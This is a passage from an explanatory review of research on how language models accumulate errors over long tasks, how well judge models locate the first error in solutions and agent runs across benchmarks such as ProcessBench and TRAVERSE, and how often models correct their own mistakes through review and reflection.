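*Beyond pass@1* (2026) applies the formula to whole tasks. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so it should complete about 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in their errors, but that doesn't fully explain them, since a run that has failed can't fail again. Perhaps the later parts were harder even after a good start, or the long tasks were harder in other ways. On average, though, the ten models in the study did better than the formula predicts. They completed 76.3% of short tasks, which implies about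 34% of long ones, but they completed 50.5%.

Even on simple repetitive tasks, Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that pⁿ fits poorly. They suppose that small internal errors build up over the length of a task, and that the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. With two directions, it simplifies to

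accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose that a model gets 63% of tasks right at length 100. Then pⁿ predicts 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200, while this formula predicts 98% and 22%. Accuracy stays nearly perfect for longer and then drops faster, which can look like a sudden loss of ability.

The full formula fitted most of the results for three models on eight tasks. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when the prompt specified one method.

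### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A sudden drop of this kind started an argument in 2025 about whether language models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size, with 25 attempts at each size and a simulator to check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. The solver can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

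The models' accuracy fell to almost zero on all four puzzles once the puzzles were large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at about eight disks, which require 255 moves. As accuracy neared collapse, the models wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they had room for longer ones. They failed at about the same point even when given the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and had trouble following logical steps.

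One reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected to the demand for a complete list of moves. In preliminary tests, several models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. This is good evidence that they knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out themselves. The reply also points out that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, since each move in this puzzle takes very little work to choose.

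Another reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), notes that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Failures on the impossible puzzles are not evidence of poor reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues argue that models that begin the Tower of Hanoi correctly already know the plan and fail in carrying it out. Raju and Netrapalli tested a similar idea by giving models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. They used ten disks, labelled at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed, and the curve fitted their formula for accumulating errors. In both this experiment and the original one, models failed at long solutions even when they had the algorithm, so the disagreement is largely over whether to call that a failure of reasoning.

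Accumulated slips are a good explanation for failures on the Tower of Hanoi, but a poor one for failures on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but only about four in River Crossing. It failed River Crossing even with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing may be rarer in training data.

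Later work supports separating length from difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and finds that models could solve larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi than of puzzles with many constraints or many possible moves. GPT-5 Pro solved larger puzzles than the other models, but it also failed as the sizes increased. *LEAD* (2026) describes a more informative design, in which the model writes down each move and the resulting position. A scorer can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

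### Long tasks for current models

Measuring a task's length is harder when an agent chooses its own steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the length a task requires from the length of a particular run, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work, the number of operations, from depth, the number of turns that must happen one after another. Creating fifty folders takes many operations, but an agent can issue all the commands in one turn. Fixing an unfamiliar error takes at least two turns, because the agent has to see the error message first.

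Huang and colleagues told two models how many turns they had and estimated each task's depth as the smallest limit under which either model could pass. Of 296 solved tasks from four automatically generated collections, 94% needed no more than three turns. Those tasks hardly test whether an agent can act on one result after another, even if they look long.

Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks, most of them with six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, completing 47%, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 44%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, compared with 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Over six segments, this modest difference grew into completion rates of 47% and 16%. The averages are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power must give the overall completion rate, apart from rounding, whether or not the segments are independent.

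Performance also falls as tasks get longer in other 2026 tests. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which simulates scientific investigations, a strong model solved most of the short investigations but only 8 of the 14 with eight stages. A scripted solver solved 13 of those 14. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks, but its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. Scores on long tasks can therefore depend heavily on the software around the model.

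### Checking and repair in long tasks

Sinha and colleagues' running-total task comes close to isolating execution, because the model receives the plan and any error counts as failure. Even there, a model that writes out its reasoning can check its work before answering. Most agent tasks leave far more room to correct mistakes because they are graded on the final state of the files or the server, so an agent can take several wrong steps and still succeed.

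How often agents recover from mistakes depends partly on the feedback they receive. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents doing general computer tasks usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks.

Checking can also greatly improve results without a change of model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The system splits the puzzle into single moves, calls the model several times for each one, and chooses the move by vote. If each call is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 99.97% of the time. Over 100 steps, that raises the chance of getting every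 step right from 37% to 97%.

A score on long tasks doesn't isolate a model's ability to carry out steps in order unless the test supplies the plan and doesn't allow errors to be corrected. On ordinary agent tasks, a model may score high because it makes few errors or because it, or the system around it, corrects many.

Failed runs often contain the information needed to notice the error. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

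## Finding the error in a given solution

Tests of error detection give a judge, usually a language model, a problem and a worked solution. The judge has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. For the pencil solution that contains 8 × 15 = 130, the right response is "step 2". Most of these tests stop at the first error because readers can disagree about whether a later step that builds on it is wrong.

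### From word sorting to competition mathematics

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, BIG-Bench Mistake. The test contains 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise checked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly on where the first error was. A program labelled most of the solutions to the fifth task, which involves closing brackets in the right order.

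GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it gave the right response for only 53% of the solutions. The models were good at repairing a solution once they knew where the error was, so Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding the error was the main obstacle. When models judged every step separately instead of the whole solution at once, they wrongly reported errors in more of the correct solutions because they had more chances to make that mistake.

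*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeats the test with models trained to reason at length. It reports that they can identify the errors and interprets this as a sign of emerging metacognition. However, PaLM 2 generated the solutions, so by Nelson and Narens's definition the newer models were doing object-level work on another model's text.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) moved the task to harder mathematics. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from GSM8K to Olympiad level. Some models wrote many tiny steps and others a few long paragraphs, so another model divided the solutions into steps of similar size.

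People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error. Even they hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the organisers gave them reference solutions. Three experts reviewed each solution being checked, and a fourth and fifth did so if necessary, until three agreed. The organisers discarded about 30% of solutions because the experts never reached agreement or the solutions failed another check. The benchmark may therefore leave out some of the hardest cases.

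The labels also showed that scoring only the final answer can miss many errors on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. These figures are for open models from 2024.

### Natural and inserted errors

The errors in BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench are natural, meaning that a model made them while trying to solve the problem. Some other tests insert an error into a correct solution. The tester can then choose the error's type and position, and doesn't have to pay experts to find it.

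Inserted errors can be unrealistically easy to find. Suppose a tester changes 120 to 130 in the second line of a correct pencil solution, but leaves the third line as 144 − 120 = 24. The two lines contradict each other, so a judge can find the fault without multiplying anything. A solver who had arrived at 130 would have used it in the next line. The tester could rewrite the later lines to match, but would still have to guess what kinds of mistakes solvers make.

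Natural errors are more realistic than artificial ones, but they reflect the kinds of mistakes that the models that wrote the solutions tend to make. A test built from old models' mistakes may be a poor measure of how well a judge would find the mistakes of new models.

### Scoring the judge

Plain accuracy is a poor score for a judge because it depends on how many of the solutions are faulty. ProcessBench measures accuracy separately on faulty solutions, where the judge must name the exact step, and on correct ones, where it must report no error. The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, a and b:

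F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A judge that locates the error in 40% of faulty solutions and clears 90% of correct ones has an F1 score of 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 55%. This harmonic mean is below the ordinary average of 65% because it gives more weight to the lower rate. A judge that always answers "no error" gets 100% on correct solutions but 0% on faulty ones, so its F1 is zero. A judge that always marks the first step as wrong also has an F1 of zero, because it never clears a correct solution.

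If a test includes no correct solutions, a judge can score well by always blaming the first step, even if it can't detect errors. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI systems doing scientific work, includes 116 runs with at least one error. In 68.1% of them, the first error came at the first step, so a judge that always blamed that step would score 68.1% on these runs.

GPT-4o had an average F1 of 61.9 on ProcessBench in 2024, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had 87.9. Zheng and colleagues also tested process reward models, which developers train specifically to score individual steps. The best of these reached only 56.5.

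### Science, logic and the work of agents

Judges do worse outside mathematics. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning for *LSR-Ben*. Fifteen models wrote the solutions, and three annotators with bachelor's degrees looked for the first error in each. When the annotators disagreed, they had two rounds to read one another's reasons and change their answers. The researchers kept solutions on which at least two annotators finally agreed, and discarded about 15% overall.

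The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 of 64.4 on LSR-Ben and 84.4 on ProcessBench. GPT-5.5 had 58.9 and 80.1. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score on LSR-Ben from 50.1 to 58.9 but added less than a point for Gemini.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to subject matter, but solution length probably contributes too. Solutions average 13.7 steps in LSR-Ben and 7.1 in ProcessBench. If a judge has an independent 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, it will accept 81% of correct 7-step solutions but only 65% of correct 14-step ones. Gemini's two lowest scores, 50.1 for deduction and 52.5 for analogy, were in the fields with the longest solutions. But length can't be the whole explanation, because solutions in chemistry and computer science have the same average length, and Gemini scored 56.5 on one and 72.0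 on the other.

Models with similar scores can fail in different ways. On faulty solutions, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning marked a step before the labelled error as wrong 42% of the time and missed the labelled error 18% of the time. The four best process reward models marked an earlier step as wrong 23% of the time on average and missed the error 53% of the time. GPT-5.5 was also surprisingly weak at detecting computational errors, missing 43% of them but only 11% of the cases in which a solution contradicted the facts in the problem.

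An agent's work is harder to judge because an action can be unhelpful without being wrong. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. An agent that opens a valid web address and gets an error page has made no mistake, so that step gets 0.

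After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. This rule makes labels more consistent, but it also lets a judge label most steps correctly without finding the first error. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 3 of a 10-step run and never recovers. A judge that marks only steps 5 to 10 as wrong gets 8 of the 10 labels right but misses the first error.

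Fan and colleagues therefore report both step accuracy and first-error accuracy for 20 models. Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning did best on both, with 81.6% and 65.8%. The smallest Llama model scored 35.3% and 37.5%. Across models, the two measures have a correlation of 0.90. Judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, and the models whose mistakes Fan and colleagues examined in detail too often called steps correct.

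First-error accuracy is less demanding than F1 in one respect, because it gives a judge full credit for reporting no error on an error-free run. A judge that never reports an error therefore has an accuracy equal to the share of runs that are error-free.

The experts could consult labels from three language models while they worked, which might have biased them. Fan and colleagues had other people label 100 runs without the models' labels, and their labels matched the experts' on 84% of steps. Two experts who could consult the models' labels had agreed with each other on 89%. Some bias is possible, but it can't easily explain Gemini's lead, since none of the models' labels came from Gemini.

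Errors are much harder to find in long runs. Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark from their marked-up agent runs. It has 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. They tested six judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every judge either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones.

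| Benchmark | What the judge reads | Best score among general-purpose models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Solutions in mathematics | 84.4 in 2026 (87.9 in 2024) | F1 |
| LSR-Ben | Solutions in science and logic | 64.4 | F1 |
| AgentProcessBench | Agent runs, mostly under 20 steps | 65.8% | First-error accuracy |
| TRAVERSE | Agent runs of up to 200 steps | 26.8% (software), 32.3% (computer use) | Share of first mistakes found |

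Scores on ProcessBench are probably near their ceiling. The best score in Sun and colleagues' 2026 tests is no higher than o1-mini's in 2024, although differences in prompts and settings could account for a few points. The labels also limit how high a score can meaningfully go. The first three experts agreed on the location of the error in only 48% of the benchmark's faulty Omni-MATH solutions, so a judge that disagrees with one of these labels may sometimes be right.

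Models still have a lot of room to improve on the other three benchmarks. None of these results include newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they may understate how well the best models can now judge solutions.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

A judge that reads a solution from the beginning will usually blame the first step that looks wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reasoning may have gone wrong earlier. A bad step can seem to follow from everything before it and look suspicious only when its consequences appear.

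The pencil solution began by dividing the 144 pencils among the 8 classes. Its first false statement is the conclusion that the school has 3 pencils left, but a teacher would trace the mistake back to the division.

To find where an inconsistency began, Wang, Yang and colleagues check whether each step follows from what came before and whether it properly supports the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method divides that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. It then lists up to five candidate steps, rewrites each one, and tests whether the inconsistency disappears. A language model uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

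On short school problems from ProcessBench, this made little difference compared with checking only forward. With one of four models, the share of errors located rose from 71% to 77%, but the share of correct solutions recognized as correct fell from 97% to 91%. With the other three, the share of errors located rose by at most two percentage points.

The gain was larger on an arithmetic task with adjustable depth. At the shallowest setting, the forward method scored 99.4% and the new one 98.4%. At the deepest, they scored 46.6% and 56.5%. This fits the idea that errors become harder to trace as their consequences spread, but the new method also does more checking, which might help by itself. The experiments don't show how often the origin and the first visible error differ in ordinary solutions.

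Finding the error is hard partly because "where the reasoning went wrong" can reasonably be defined in several ways. In ProcessBench, the model must identify the first incorrect step. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, so a sensible decision that ruins a run through bad luck does not count.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines the failure point by the chance of recovery. Researchers have a model continue the solution 8 or 16 times from each of many points and record how often it reaches the right answer. The failure point is the first step from which the success rate stays at or below a threshold. By this definition, writing 8 × 15 = 130 would not be the failure point if most continuations went back and fixed it.

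The error's location then depends on which model continues the solution. Zheng and colleagues criticise a similar way of labelling steps for this reason, and because continuations can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. But a label that marks only the first incorrect step doesn't show whether the error mattered. Later reasoning may correct it, as Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

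The choice of definition should depend on what the judge is for. The first sign of trouble is enough to halt an agent before it does damage, but someone who wants to repair the work needs to find the origin, or the same fault will keep causing new errors. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most were consequences of earlier ones. The mistakes that started a failure were usually in reasoning or planning. A language model classified the mistakes, and a second model agreed with it only moderately about which ones were consequences.

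### Whether good solvers are good judges

Ordinary benchmarks would already measure skill at finding errors if skill at solving problems guaranteed it. The two skills are probably connected. A judge that can solve the problem has a correct answer to compare with the solution, and the experts who labelled ProcessBench worked more confidently when they knew how to solve the problem. Larger models in the same family also tend to be better judges, and all but one of the judges in Zheng and colleagues' tests did better on school problems than on Olympiad problems.

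Fan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between models' accuracy in judging steps and their accuracy in judging whether a whole run succeeded. Both measure how well a model judges runs it didn't produce, so the correlation doesn't show how well the judges would have done the tasks themselves.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the two skills more directly in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B only on problems that it usually solved. The model read a solution and judged whether one particular step was right. Half of the steps were right, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 64.4% on GSM8K problems and 55.4% on the harder MATH500. It therefore had little ability to recognise mistakes in solutions to problems it could usually solve.

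The model was then trained in a game where a critic either pointed out a real error in its answer or argued against a correct one, and the model had to decide whether to change its answer. On MATH500, its accuracy at judging steps rose by 12 points, to 67.5%, while its accuracy at solving problems rose by only about 2 points, to 51.7%. This is good evidence that the two skills can improve separately. However, the model was small, and GPT-4o chose which steps to label as wrong, so some labels may be mistaken.

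On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 61.2, while Alibaba's mathematics-specialised version had 45.5. The 7B versions scored 32.6 and 19.9 respectively. The specialised models were presumably better at mathematics, but their training may have made them worse at following instructions for an unfamiliar task. A low score could therefore reflect trouble following the instructions as well as a failure to notice errors.

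A judge can also be far smaller than the models it checks. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on examples of agents' mistakes. Scout located first mistakes better than the six general-purpose judges and also worked on scientific tasks, which were not in its training data. Having Scout choose among several attempts by the same agent raised the success rate on a set of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. A model's ability to detect errors evidently depends heavily on being trained to do it.

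Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioProcessBench*, found a similarly loose connection between answering questions about sound recordings and finding errors in reasoning about them. Models that answered more questions correctly tended to be better at finding errors, but there were clear exceptions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was relatively good at answering questions but poor at finding errors, and the smaller 3B version was better at finding them.

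Zhao and colleagues also compared how well models judged their own reasoning and that of other models. The two strongest open models, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1, were worse at judging their own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answer may accept the false assumptions it made when answering. Another possibility is that strong models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how well different judges do on the same model's reasoning.

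## Correcting one's own errors

A model that can find errors may still be unable to correct its own work. Self-correction involves suspecting that something is wrong, locating the error, repairing it, and leaving correct work alone. Correct work includes right answers to other problems and the correct steps in a faulty solution. A model that starts the problem again may remove the error without locating it.

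A test measures only the steps that the experimenter leaves to the model.

| What the experimenter does | Suspecting | Locating | Repairing | Leaving correct work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to review every answer | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Asks for another attempt only if the answer is wrong | Experimenter | Model | Model | Experimenter |
| Points out the faulty step | Experimenter | Experimenter | Model | Not tested |
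| Includes only wrong answers, without saying so | Model | Model | Model | Not tested |

If every answer in a test is wrong, the test doesn't penalize a model for doubting all of them. Wang and colleagues' training game avoids this problem because its critics challenge both right and wrong answers, although they also locate any real error for the model.

### When a review raises the score

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and k the share of right answers that it spoils. The review changes the score by

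gain = (1 − a) × f − a × k.

A model that starts at 90% accuracy has nine right answers for every wrong one. To keep its accuracy from falling when it revises its answers, it has to correct wrong answers at no less than nine times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones.

*REIN* (2026) reports these rates for a model trained to reflect on a draft and withhold doubtful answers. The model fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The net gain was 60 right answers, or 1.9 percentage points, ignoring any right drafts it withheld. At the same rates, a model that started at 95% accuracy would lose 0.3 points by reviewing its work. A change in the final score is therefore a poor measure of skill at self-correction unless the test also reports f and k.

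### Outside help in the 2023 experiments

In early reports of language models correcting their own reasoning, the models often had outside help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of these experiments with and without that help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

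| Model and benchmark | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the answer key determines which answers the model revises, the score can't fall, because the model never changes a right answer. The score can also rise without any reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that picked a new option at random whenever it was wrong would fix half its errors in two attempts. This guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%, nearly its actual score with the key, and GPT-4's to 91%, well above its actual score with the key.

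Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong than wrong to right on GSM8K. Its accuracy fell sharply on CommonSenseQA, mostly because it abandoned right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them.

Huang and colleagues found two other ways an evaluation can overstate the benefit of self-correction. One is to give the model extra attempts. When several copies of a model debated GSM8K problems and produced nine responses in total, they scored 83.0%, but a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. The other is to explain the task more fully in the review prompt than in the first prompt. An earlier method that did this appeared to raise scores on a constrained writing task from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in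 the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Fixing an error without noticing it

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to score the steps of self-correction separately on harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%, so it must have fixed many errors that it failed to report when asked, perhaps by solving the problem again. However, the detection test included only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution incorrect.

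Li also asked the models to locate each error before trying to fix it. GPT-3.5 and Claude then fixed fewer errors, and Li concludes that this step hurt all three models tested. But the third, DeepSeek-Chat, fixed 8 of its 30 errors with the step and 5 without it, too few to draw a conclusion either way. GPT-3.5 and Claude may have done worse because they located errors wrongly, since Tyen and colleagues had found that models repaired solutions well when given the true location.

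Newer models often score higher after reviewing their own work, even without feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The largest gains were on SAT, a logic task in which the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy a formula. Solutions can be hard to find but are easy to check. Reviewing raised Mistral Large's score from 35% to 65% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 79% to 93%, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the items.

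Models were much worse at keeping correct answers on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of the items but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%, so its score went from 35.0% to 34.5%. It lost more than a third of the answers it had originally got right.

Across the tasks in that collection, models gained more from reviewing when answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. This supports the explanation only roughly, because two language models rated how easy the answers were to check. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare reviewing with a vote among separate attempts, so some of the gains may come from having another try.

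### The same error as the model's own and the user's

A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests which is the case by placing the same error either in the user's message, which the model answers, or in the model's own response, which it continues. For example, a model may stop after "The answer is 3" when that sentence is placed in its own response to 1 + 1, though it replies that the answer is 2 when the same sentence is in the user's message.

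The benchmark has three sets of items: 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with inserted reasoning errors, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had made naturally. Tsui measures the difference between the two positions as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error it has to correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer on 80% of items when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

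Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With extended reasoning off, Qwen3-14B corrected 12% of errors in its own response, and 87% when the experimenter added "Wait". With extended reasoning on, it corrected 84% without the added word. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot.

Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data. In several collections used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the traces were about mathematics, although most of the test was, so the model probably learned to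 reconsider its work more often rather than learning more mathematics.

This is strong evidence that a model can fail to correct an error it is able to correct, but the 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often that happens in ordinary use. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Most natural errors were evidently harder to recognise than the inserted ones. The benchmark contains only errors, so the success of "Wait" doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would turn into wrong ones.

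The two positions differ in more than whose error it is. A model replying to a user has to start a new turn, while a model continuing its own response can end it. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these effects.

### Recovery from errors inserted into a trace

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning traces of four open reasoning models. Each model then finished its trace and gave a final answer. The researchers scored the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

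On GSM8K problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces corrected the error within the trace in under 6% of cases. Yet in 55–78% of cases, they gave the right final answer after a trace that ended in a wrong one. In one example, the trace ended with $20, but the model then correctly answered $18. Qwen3-4B corrected errors within the trace more often, in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on the harder MATH500. In another 20% and 11% of cases, respectively, it gave the right final answer despite a wrong one at the end of the trace.

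A model could recover silently by remembering the answer to a well-known problem or by ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern on new, unpublished problems, so memory is an unlikely explanation. The pattern also persisted when they hid the question before the model gave its final answer, so that it had to rely on the faulty trace. Even then, a model might rework the problem from numbers quoted in the trace.

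Recovery was much rarer when the models made the errors themselves. Phan and colleagues report that at most 1.9% of ordinary solutions combined a wrong trace with a right final answer, but most ordinary solutions had no error to recover from. Among wrong traces, the highest recovery rate was about 11%. Inserted errors are probably easier to repair because the model could usually have done the calculation correctly.

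The researchers averaged the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, during final answers that recovered from an inserted error. They then subtracted the average during ordinary right answers and called the difference the "critique vector". Among the words this vector made more likely, "Wait" and "however" ranked near the top for one model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for another.

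Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to almost 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also helped all four models find errors in ProcessBench solutions. This is good evidence that the vector affects checking, but the benefit was small on ordinary problems. No model solved more than one extra problem out of 30 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Adding the vector also sometimes made models reject correct solutions, so part of its effect may be to make them more likely to reject any solution, rather than better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

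### How often reflection changes the first answer

Reasoning models often keep working after they have reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied this later work in eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every point in a trace where the solver reached a possible final answer, and the researchers counted the text between consecutive answers as reflection. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% of them correct.

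Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer had therefore cut the number of wrong answers by about a fifth. The method also misses corrections made before the first answer. A trace that corrects 8 × 15 from 130 to 120 before giving the right answer, 24, counts as right on the first try. This may explain why reasoning models correct inserted errors well on Self-Correction Bench but rarely change an answer once they have one.

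Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut off after either the first or the sixth answer. The longer traces, which contain more reflection, raised accuracy by about 4 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Adding more examples of successful correction to the training data made no clear difference to how often the models fixed wrong answers.

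Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reach a harsher conclusion, that later solutions introduce more errors than they correct. They excluded cases where both the first solution and the later ones were right. In the remaining cases for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one 15.5% of the time and a wrong answer into a right one 5.4% of the time. Yet Kang and colleagues found that stopping the same model at its first answer lowered its accuracy on the same exam from 70.8% to 65.0%. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues score the later solutions, while Kang and colleagues score the model's final answer, which can still be its first answer even if a later solution was worse.

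Other measurements also find little benefit from unprompted reflection. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. The newer MiniMax-M2 monitored its work more effectively. Chen and colleagues chose open models because they needed unaltered reasoning traces, so their results may not hold for the leading closed models.

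When a model reconsiders may matter more than how often it does. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined over a million traces and found that models rarely changed reasoning strategy spontaneously, and that these changes seldom improved accuracy. Prompting a model to change strategy when it was highly uncertain about what to write next did reliably improve accuracy.

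### When "wait" leads to a real check

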